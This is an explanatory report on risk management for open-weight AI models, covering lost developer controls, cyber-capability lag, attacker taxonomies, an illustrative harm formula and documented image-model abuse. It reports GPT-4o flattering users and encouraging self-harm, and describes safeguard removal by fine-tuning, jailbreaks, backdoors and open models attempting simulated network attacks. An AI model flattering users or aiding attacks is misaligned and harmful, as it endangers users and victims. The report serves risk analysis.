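# Risk management for open-weight AI models: how harm depends on who uses them and for what

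## What does a developer give up when it publishes a model's weights?

An AI language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and change it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, takes far less computing power than training from scratch. People use it to add a language that the original data lacked, or to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

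Developers who keep their weights private offer hosted access. Users type into a website, or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), and receive outputs without getting access to the weights. A model offered only this way is called closed, while an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes several intermediate options. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, widen access in steps (a staged release), or publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce.

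An "open-weight" release includes less than an "open source" one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none of them supplies the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, asks for. Some developers do release more, such as a public consortium in Switzerland that published a national model's weights, data and training code together. Missing data makes it harder for outsiders to work out what a model has learned or to rebuild it, but does little to hinder someone who only wants to run or alter the model, so the difference matters less for risk than one might expect.

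A model that is free to download can also be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end graphics chips even in compressed form, which cost about $200,000 before servers. A small model distilled from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 (trained to imitate the larger one) runs on a personal computer. Today's largest open models need far more hardware than Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's latest model as "3T-class", or roughly three trillion weights. At one byte per weight, just loading it would take nearly forty of the chips in the Llama estimate, at a cost of about a million dollars. Further compression lowers that figure, and most people would rent the machines anyway.

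### Control by control

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, go through the ways in which publication weakens a developer's hand. Set beside what a closed provider can do, the losses look like this:

| Control | Provider of a closed model | Developer of an open-weight model, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Can require an account or proof of identity | Cannot tell who holds a copy |
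| Filter inputs and outputs | Runs separate programs that block suspect requests and answers | Can publish the filters too, but users can switch them off |
| Watch for abuse | Can review requests and link those from one account | Sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| Suspend accounts | Can cut a user off | Has no account to suspend |
| Patch | Can swap in a corrected model for everyone at once | Can publish a better version, which nobody has to install |
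| Withdraw | Can switch the model off | Can take down its own download page, but copies remain |
| Train the model to refuse | Has the other six controls as backup | Has little else, and anyone with the weights can undo it |

Much of a closed provider's protection comes from classifiers outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues think such tools are well worth publishing alongside the weights, and a company building an honest product has good reason to leave them on. But anyone with access to the weights can trivially disable them. The remaining safeguards are those inside the weights, mainly the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A later section covers how easily others can remove these.

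When a model runs on the user's own hardware, the developer cannot monitor its use because it receives none of the prompts or answers. This confidentiality makes open models attractive to hospitals and banks. A hospital, for example, can process patient records without disclosing them to anyone. A person writing malware gets the same confidentiality, and no technical change by the developer could remove it for that person while preserving it for the hospital.

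Open and closed releases differ most in whether the developer can withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. After the release, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI also published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and a warning, but it could not have recalled the copies. The fault in GPT-4o was a mistake that reached ordinary users and had nothing to do with criminals. Being unable to withdraw a model therefore increases the harm that developers' mistakes can do, as well as the harm from misuse.

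Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that the developer can't recall copies already made. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ending a service can still make a model much less accessible, and a takedown from Hugging Face presumably puts off casual users. But people can share the files in other ways. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could be asked to stop. NTIA points out that takedown requests are more effective for very large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres. Other companies can therefore still have some control over how widely a model runs after its developer can no longer recall it.

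Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to evade the model's training, and researchers have removed safeguards through providers' own fine-tuning services. But a closed model's provider can detect these methods, block them, and ban the accounts involved. The publisher of an open-weight model has to get its safeguards right before release. It may also run a hosted service, as Moonshot AI does for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and there it keeps all the controls in the table, but users can avoid those controls by running the model elsewhere.

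A developer also gives up much of its ability to know how its model is changed and used. Other people modify a released model and often publish the result, which others modify in turn, across several countries. Anyone along the chain can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), and it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. Casper and colleagues note that even researchers struggle to find out how far these modified versions spread and what people do with them. A developer may therefore never learn whether its judgement before release was sound.

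### Why publish anyway

Much of the appeal of open weights comes from the same features that take control away from the developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, and a stable base that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to the weights. Cost matters a lot too. At advertised prices, one long hacking test cost AISI about $85 on two Claude models from the US company Anthropic, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Models adapted to run locally also work in places that hosted services do not reach. Mozilla reports that farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with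 no signal. These are mostly benefits to users, but they bring the developer a following, which matters to a company competing with richer rivals. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights.

### How capable open models are now

The loss of control matters because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability, found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days between the first time a public closed model reached an open model's score and the open model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model,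 was 175 days behind on 1 December. Laboratories may have had private models at these levels earlier, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

Public benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which developers had not seen. GLM-5.2 scored about 42% on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, although the two were level on a public set of competition mathematics problems, nearly all of which both models solved. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six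 months earlier in December 2025.

Hacking ability is a better indicator of misuse risk than a general score, and governments have measured it most carefully in their published work. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated network attacks, in which the model must plan and carry out a long chain of steps unaided, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These results give an estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's own tests also put GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The evidence that the lag has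 narrowed is weaker, since the later estimate is based on two open models, and AISI considers the network simulations less reliable evidence than the short tasks because there are few of them.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. In one test, models were given known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and had to write working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the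 attack in one attempt out of ten. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the leading models averaged between 28 and 29.

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts, a low rate for a product, may be enough for an attacker who can rerun it cheaply. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once someone gives it access to the network and directs it to attack. Their simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the finding does not extend to well-defended targets. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in these tests.

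Open models have since improved. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model built complete attacks unaided. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed equally well on three new and better-defended network simulations, though neither completed the hardest simulation. Claude Mythos 5 had represented the closed frontier in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released about five months later. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, while the capabilities available to everyone have increased. In July, AISI had declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that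 closed models made in the spring, but on this evidence they largely have.

People who have a model's weights can keep improving it after release, so a test on release day measures only what the model can do at that point. For example, Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a good deal more training, and Kimi K3's weights were already public. Few outsiders could pay for training on that scale.

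AISI treats the lag as preparation time, currently about half a year or less, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before everyone has similar tools without the same safeguards. Before publishing, a developer can test its model and choose which safeguards to build in, but it cannot control what matters most to the risk, which is who downloads the weights, what hardware and skill they have, and what they want to do. NTIA also warned that evidence that would have justified holding a model back may appear only after its release.

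## How does harm depend on users' resources and goals?

A model that writes convincing scam emails increases harm only if scammers use it and writing emails was what held them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, used this example to argue that tests of a model's abilities cannot by themselves measure its risk. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and could write fluent phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, and the group attributed the fall to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing was probably not what limited them. Some may not even want good writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda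 cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

This evidence is a few years old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how AI changes the expected losses from nine kinds of cyberattack, and found that the AI of late 2025 increased losses most for phishing by amateurs. That estimate came from a language model playing the part of security experts, so it is weaker evidence than a count of real attacks, but the available counts end well before today's models. Testing how well a model writes phishing emails could not settle the disagreement, which is about what scammers lack and what they would do with help.

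### What an attacker has

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers write down who they are worried about before they test a model. Zhang describes a threat actor (a person or group that might use a model to cause harm) by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last two columns of the table show Zhang's ratings of two invented attackers, a radicalised graduate student in microbiology and a five-person criminal group that breaks into computers for money.

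| Attribute | Tiers, lowest to highest | Graduate student | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Basic: types prompts; Intermediate: runs own copy of a model; Advanced: builds tools around it; Expert: alters the weights; Pioneer: does what nobody thought possible | Intermediate | Advanced |
| Domain knowledge | Uninformed; Aware: can follow a protocol; Educated: can plan an approach; Skilled: can troubleshoot alone; Authoritative: can innovate | Educated | Aware |
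| Organisation | Siloed: up to 4 people; Group: 4–12, informal leader; Specialised: 12–30, defined roles; Structured: 30–100, central command; Institutional: over 100, keeps its knowledge when people leave | Siloed | Group |
| Infrastructure | General: whatever the public can get; Privileged: access to restricted facilities; Dedicated: owns purpose-built facilities; Extensive: runs them on a large scale | Privileged | Dedicated |
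| Money | Minimal: under $1,000; Low: to $50,000; Moderate: to $1 million; High: to $10 million; Substantial: above that | Minimal | Moderate |
| Time | Impulsive: under a day; Expedient: to a week; Deliberate: to a month; Sustained: to six months; Enduring: longer | Sustained | Expedient |

Technical sophistication and domain knowledge are separate because people often have one without the other. A virologist may have used AI only through a chatbot, and a machine learning engineer may not know how to grow a virus. The less domain knowledge users have, the more the model has to supply. Much laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and find it hard to write down. Zhang cites research that identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on past weapons programmes. Organisation matters because a larger group can divide the work and carry on after a failure.

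The money category covers what attackers could buy beyond the infrastructure they already control. Zhang bases its tiers on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. The stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 cost at most $75. Nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin. With AI, money also buys repeated attempts. Zhang cites AISI's finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when allowed to generate more text, so a test on a small budget can understate what a richer attacker would achieve.

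The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang uses records of how long American terrorists planned, which exist for only 272 of 1,360 cases. In about one in five of those 272 cases, planning took ten days or less. For hacking, Zhang uses data on how long intruders stayed inside a network before someone noticed, with a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that planning and intrusion are different phases of an attack, so the two sets of figures are only rough guides.

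The two profiles lead to different tests. The student already knows the biology and has months to spare, so Zhang would test whether the model helps as a collaborator, for example by planning around practical obstacles. Suitable volunteers would have doctorates. The criminal group has tools and money but knows little about any particular victim, so a useful test would measure whether the model speeds up research on targets and supplies missing know-how over several sessions in a short period. A policy that classed both attackers as "moderately capable" would lead to a single test that fit at least one of them poorly.

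Zhang's own ratings also show that the tiers are easy to misapply. Zhang describes the student as having little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the Basic tier, but rates the student Intermediate, the tier for people who run their own models. The criminal group rents its infrastructure but is rated in the tier for attackers who own theirs. The first discrepancy matters a good deal for open weights, because someone who can only use a chatbot depends on a company to host the model and can be refused, while someone who can run a copy doesn't need the company.

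### What an attacker wants

Zhang builds the taxonomy around "capacities", so it has no row for motive, although both profiles depend on one. Without the words "radicalised" and "financially motivated", the profiles would describe an ordinary microbiologist and perhaps a small security firm. Motive would be easy to add, because Zhang already adapts the scale of technical sophistication from STIX, a data standard with a separate list of motives that includes ideology, revenge and personal gain.

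The UK's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on threats such as disloyal staff, considers capability, opportunity and motivation all necessary for malign behaviour, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). Publishing a model's weights gives everyone who downloads them capability and opportunity, but not motivation. However, by making attacks easier, it may tempt people whose motivation was previously too weak.

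Profit is the usual motive for hacking. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) introduces the American telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, which this year covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security company's digest of the study, gives money as the motive in 88% of cases and espionage in 13%, with some overlap. These figures exclude misuse other than attacks on organisations' data, such as harassment or weapons-making, so they are weak evidence about motives for misusing AI in general.

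Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect profit-seekers to adopt AI when it makes an existing crime cheaper or lets them reach many more victims at once. Because these people respond to incentives, better defences may send them elsewhere or make them change method. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware gang that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. The damage per victim also tends to be limited, because a gang wants a sum the victim can pay. In the scenarios Murray and colleagues modelled, a gang seeks about $100,000 from a small company and $1 million from a large one.

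People with an ideological cause may want to do as much damage as they can, and may not care what happens to them. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of secret tampering with AI systems, lists prosecution or military retaliation as what terrorists risk if caught. That would stop most thieves but is a weak deterrent to someone prepared to die. The same study rates terrorists' technical ability as moderate and their budgets as tight, which fits Zhang's figures on cheap plots. If such people are held back by a lack of skill, a model that supplies it could matter more to them than to a professional criminal. This is a large part of why developers worry about novices and biological weapons, even though very few novices want one.

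States usually have the skill to carry out attacks already, and their aims can limit the harm they do. In two of the scenarios in Murray and colleagues, a government's hackers prepare to black out part of the American electricity grid during a future crisis. In one they target a regional power company, and in the other they target a much larger one and want to do billions of dollars of damage. In both they mean to stay below the level that would provoke all-out retaliation. Better tools might make such an attack more reliable without making it any larger. State attackers also differ in what they want. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports from the 2025 edition of Verizon's study that state-sponsored hackers were spying in 74% of incidents and after money in 28%. Murray and colleagues assume that intent can be inferred from the type of attacker and the method.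 That keeps their model manageable, but these figures suggest that the assumption will sometimes mislead.

People acting out of personal malice need the fewest resources. VERIS, the vocabulary Verizon uses to record incidents, has separate codes for grudges and for fun, according to a list Maroney posted to a standards group's mailing list. Someone can make a fake nude picture of a former partner with a small image model, no organisation and almost no money. This person would rank near the bottom on every one of Zhang's scales. A developer that looked only for capable attackers would miss this case, although fake intimate images are among the best-documented harms from open models.

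VERIS also has a code for incidents in which nobody meant any harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes human error among the sources of threat. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. One of the framework's examples is a user who fine-tunes a model on harmless data and weakens its safeguards without noticing. Another is a flaw in a popular base model that reappears in every product built on it. Deterrence does not prevent such accidents, but clear documentation might, since the people responsible would rather avoid them.

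### How developers describe attackers

Zhang surveyed the twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by 21 April 2026. These policies state which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Zhang copied every description of an attacker, keeping those for cyberattacks separate from those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

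Magic, a small American developer, gave the most detailed description of an attacker. It describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon refers to a moderately skilled attacker, which it says could mean one with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking. Others use phrases such as "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" without defining them. Anthropic describes several levels of attacker for biological and similar weapons but none for hacking. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attackers in either area.

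Evaluators have to decide how many tries a model gets at each task, and Zhang asks whether five or a hundred better represents the attacker's time and money. A policy that says only "well-resourced" doesn't specify the number, so two companies can publish results that look comparable even though one tested for a hurried amateur and the other for a patient team.

According to Zhang, the major developers of open-weight models say the least about potential attackers, and MiniMax and DeepSeek have largely published nothing of this kind. These developers have the most reason to do this work, since they cannot correct a wrong guess about attackers after releasing the weights. However, Zhang surveyed companies with published policies, so those without one were bound to be missing. A company may also have thought about attackers without publishing its conclusions. The twelve companies surveyed include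 Meta and OpenAI, which have both released open-weight models, so the lack of published work is more characteristic of particular companies than of open release.

Z.ai has since become a partial exception. Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on ready-made software and published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model with freely available tools on a single powerful machine. Professional teams have the engineers to retrain the whole model and build automated systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. These categories rank people by what they can do to a model, which is close to Zhang's first attribute with money added. They don't reflect what people know about the harm itself, so a leading virologist who only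 types prompts counts as an ordinary user.

### A simple formula for added harm

A rough calculation shows how these factors combine. The formula below is an illustration devised for this purpose, not a published method, and all its numbers are invented. For each group of actors, multiply four terms, then add up the groups:

**Added harm = sum over groups of (number of actors) × (chance that each attempts harm) × (rise in success rate due to the model) × (damage per success)**

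A rise of 0.01 means one more success in every hundred attempts. The unit of damage is one typical success by a criminal crew.

| Group | Actors | Chance of attempt | Rise in success rate | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Criminal crews | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 | 8 |
| State teams | 50 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Total | | | | | 11.5 |

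Only ten of the million novices try anything, but each success does ten times as much damage as a crew's, assuming the novices want casualties rather than money. The state teams do the most damage per success but gain the least from the model, because a state may be able to build such a model itself, as Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said in an October 2024 interview with Tech Brew, *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*

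Suppose someone publishes a version of the model with its safeguards removed and an interface that anyone can use. The model now raises novices' success rate by 0.05 instead of 0.01, so their contribution grows from 1 to 5 and the total reaches 15.5, even though the original developer has done nothing since release and the model is no more capable. Then software companies patch the weaknesses the crews were exploiting. This halves the increase in the crews' success rate to 0.01 and their contribution to 4, which brings the total back to 11.5.

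The two situations with a total of 11.5 differ. At first, the model leads to about eight extra successful attacks, nearly all by crews. By the end, it leads to between four and five, but novices cause the largest share of the damage. A government most concerned with avoiding mass casualties would prefer the first situation, while a small business worried about ransomware would prefer the second.

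The formula counts only the rise in success rate, but a model can also lead more people to try. Suppose the crews succeeded in 10% of attempts before the release and 12% after it, and the share of crews who try rose from 0.2 to 0.25 because the work had become easier. Successes would rise from 40 to 60, so the added harm would be 20, whereas the simple formula gives 8. Murray and colleagues considered AI's effect on all four factors (the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success and the damage) and found that no single factor was the main driver across their nine scenarios. They also found that AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, which is a reason not to assume that novices always gain most.

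The formula needs a separate term for accidents, because it assigns zero harm to careless users, who never attempt any. That term could be the number of people deploying the model, multiplied by the chance of an accident and the damage it would do. Treating an attack as a single "attempt" also oversimplifies organised crime, where some hackers only steal passwords and sell them to buyers, who carry out the attack that does most of the damage.

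#### What a developer can change, and what anyone knows

A developer has the most influence over how much a model raises the success rate of attempts to cause harm. It chooses what the model learns and how hard the safeguards are to remove, and it can keep the weights private. A staged release reduces the number of actors with access, at least for a time. The chance that someone attempts harm depends mostly on motives and law enforcement, and the damage from a successful attempt depends on factors such as backups and hospital capacity. A developer can help with these indirectly, for instance by giving defenders early access so that they patch vulnerabilities sooner.

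People know least about the terms that a developer controls least, such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The experts wrote down their estimates, discussed them, and then revised them. They disagreed far more about these quantities than about probabilities of success. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because a probability cannot exceed one and the number of attackers has no such limit. But the data are also poor, because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and victims often don't disclose successful ones.

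For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare its estimates with human ones, its probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but its quantities were as much as 70% lower. The model also predicted that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the harm from top-level state espionage, partly because unreliable tools would hinder the hackers. Murray and colleagues think this prediction was also partly due to how the model handled uncertainty. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

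The invented example is just as sensitive. If one novice in 10,000 attempted harm instead of one in 100,000, the novices' contribution would rise from 1 to 10 and the original total from 11.5 to 20.5. No study in this area can distinguish between those two rates. In 2024 Bommasani said that the ability to model malicious behavior was still in its infancy compared with other areas of national security that have had decades to work on it.

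Damage is also hard to estimate because a few disasters may account for much of the expected harm, and people find it hard to judge rare disasters by intuition. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these extreme cases separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount. A developer using the formula could likewise report the novices' line on its own, since a small chance of mass casualties is too easy to overlook in a total made up mainly of thefts.

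These weaknesses rule out using the total as a forecast, but the formula can still show which assumption a decision depends on. For example, a release may look acceptable only if very few novices attempt harm. The formula can also show why people disagree. One person may expect little harm because few people are malicious, and another because the model adds little to what a search engine offers. A developer can test only the second belief before release, by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than without it.

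### Do running costs keep the largest models out of reach?

Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes a lot of computing power and expertise. If this is right, the table's row for novices matters little for the most capable models, and a developer can focus on organised groups and states. Z.ai publishes such models, so it has an interest in the claim, but the claim is plausible enough to be worth testing.

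A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about forty chips, which would cost about a million dollars to buy, far more than nearly all the plots in Zhang's data cost. Few attackers need to own the chips, however, because they can rent them. Zhang places commercially available computing in the lowest tier of infrastructure, the one open to the general public. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, forty cost $120 an hour, or just under $3,000 a day, so $50,000 pays for more than two weeks. Setting up the machines takes skill, but only at the level of the second of Zhang's five technical tiers.

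Using a model through a company that hosts it is far cheaper than running it on dedicated machines, because many customers share the hardware. Zhang quotes a price of $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for text from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. Almost anyone could afford that, or the $1.19 that AISI's long hacking test cost on DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a host can refuse requests and close accounts, as the provider of a closed model can, so an attacker who fears this has to find a less careful host or rent machines directly.

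Fine-tuning supports Tse and colleagues' argument better. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning, which might teach a model new dangerous skills, costs between $1 million and $10 million, though removing refusals costs much less. High costs limit how many people can modify a large model, but not how many can use the modified version, because only one group has to pay. Tse and colleagues acknowledge in the same framework that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. The novices in the worked example used a model modified in this way.

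An ordinary user still cannot run a model with three trillion weights on a laptop. But someone with the right equipment could host an unsafe version and charge for access, much as ransomware developers already let other criminals use their software. Users could also run smaller models themselves. These are less capable, but fake intimate images and routine scams don't require the best model available. Finding a new way to break into a well-defended system may require it. For harms of that kind, the cost of running the largest models probably delays misuse somewhat, and the length of the delay depends on how soon smaller models catch up.

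Even where the claim holds, it offers limited reassurance, because well-resourced actors include criminal businesses as well as governments. Zhang places the campaigns of Conti, a ransomware gang, in the $1 million to $10 million tier, so Conti could have afforded both the chips and the fine-tuning. States with similar budgets may gain little from an open model because they have alternatives, but a gang that cannot train its own frontier model may gain a lot. Knowing that an attacker is rich is therefore of limited use to a developer who doesn't also know what alternatives the attacker has.

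Zhang's radicalised student, at the other extreme, has less than $1,000. At the assumed rental price, this buys about eight hours on forty chips, which is not much for a project that takes months. At the hosted price, it buys more than 300 million tokens, or several thousand books' worth of text. The student could afford to use a very large model for the whole project if a company or individual were willing to host a version that answered the questions.

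## What misuse of open-weight models has been documented?

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models is making sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented. People do this with image models, which turn a description or a photograph into a new picture, although most of the debate about open weights concerns language models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) traces the sharp increase in this misuse to 2021–2022, when developers released the first open diffusion models, the type behind most image generators. People without technical training could use these models.

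### Sexual images of children

Most of the figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to view and assess child abuse imagery. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that they judged to show realistic child sexual abuse. They found 3,443 AI videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. They put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI.

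The number of still images has kept rising. Analysts found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026), so the monthly rate has nearly tripled. The new figures leave out videos (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми*, 2026), so they can't be compared with the 8,029. AI material is still a small share of what the IWF deals with. The counts depend on where analysts looked as well as on how much material exists.

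None of these totals separates open models from closed ones. The IWF concludes that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders, based mainly on what its analysts see on offenders' forums. Members there exchange LoRAs, small add-on files made by fine-tuning that enable an image model to produce a particular face or act. A LoRA works only with a base model's weights, so people who swap these files almost certainly have the weights too. One forum offered 202 fine-tuned models in December 2025, including some that reproduce the faces of identified abuse victims. Images sometimes contain hidden data naming the model and LoRA used to make them, although offenders can remove it. Some forums ban members who use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company could trace them.

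The IWF had reached a similar view by 2023, when its technology chief, Dan Sexton, said he believed offenders were downloading open-source software, running it on their own computers and modifying it (quoted in CARE, *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles*, 2023). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls modified open-weight image models the most common tools for this purpose. Casper and colleagues say the same, but they cite the IWF, so this is not independent confirmation.

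Forum evidence is direct, but it covers only some offenders. A forum that bans cloud users will contain few of them, and offenders who rely on closed services may not join forums at all. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions that people have also made abuse images with popular closed chatbots. The IWF's conclusion is therefore well supported for organised communities of offenders but less certain for other offenders.

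The use of open-weight models is least certain in cases where children make fake nudes of their classmates. In a 2023 Spanish case described by the IWF, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators identified 11 boys as involved. The images came from "nudify" apps, which undress the person in a photograph. Users of these apps and their victims may never learn which model an app runs on. In the first half of 2026, a UK service for under-18s received 420 reports of sexual images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these may involve ordinary photo editing.

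### Sexual images of adults

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, looked for tools for making deepfakes rather than the images themselves. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Each variant is a modified open model, so the involvement of open models does not have to be inferred. In a closer study of variants of two popular open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, they identified 2,083 that imitated a real person, and 96% of those imitated women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

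It is less clear what people did with the files. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not count those that others made. Download counts don't show how many were made, because one download can produce any number of images or none. About 15% of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai forbids suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the "nude" tag.

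The study has stronger evidence on how little the work requires. Creators reported needing as few as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a good home computer. About 2,800 people had uploaded celebrity variants. Around half uploaded just one, while a single user uploaded 975. Together they received roughly $1,500 in tips through the site, so few can have done it for the tips, though some may have earned more elsewhere.

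Hawkins and colleagues also offer rare evidence about the effect of a particular release. Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of the Flux LoRAs on Civitai imitated real people. Some of their makers would presumably have used Stable Diffusion if Flux had not existed, so the release did not cause all of this harm.

### Text models without safeguards

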